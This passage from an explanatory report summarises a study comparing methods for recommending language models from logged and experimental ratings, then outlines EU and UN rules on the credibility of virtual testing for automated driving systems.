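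When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the ratings so that small differences in quality mattered much more, every method did worse. Using only the experiment gave an average loss of 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for the pooled method, which had been the best overall. No method was best in all their tests, which also included a coding task.

The results also show that a method can estimate average ratings accurately and still make poor recommendations. One method used additional labels in the log to find useful features of the summaries, then learned from the experiment how users valued them. It was the worst of the six at recommending a model for each article. Of the four methods compared on estimating each model's average rating, however, it was the most accurate, with a typical error of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for the pooled method and 0.084 for using only the experiment. A language model supplied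 the ratings and the users were invented, so these differences may not be the same size in real logs.

### What safety rules require of virtual tests

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. According to its introductory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it sets criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains". Part 4 of its third annex covers the credibility of these tools and the documents a manufacturer must provide, and Part 5 covers reporting once the vehicles are in use. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems, where the human driver remains responsible, has a similar annex on virtual toolchains and is also on EUR-Lex.

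The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as Regulation 185. Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). They must also monitor their vehicles in service (Connected Automated Driving, 2026).

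The proposed companion UN technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require track tests and tests on real roads as well as virtual tests. Draft guidance for both sets of UN rules, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no new obligations.

The headings of Part 4 in the EU regulation refer to virtual toolchains in general. Neither they nor these summaries of the UN rules mention altered recordings. A manufacturer that offered results from warped or re-rendered drives as evidence would presumably have to show that they were credible, as with any other virtual test. It could, for example, compare paired real and simulated drives, and the required monitoring could later show whether the predicted failure rates were right.
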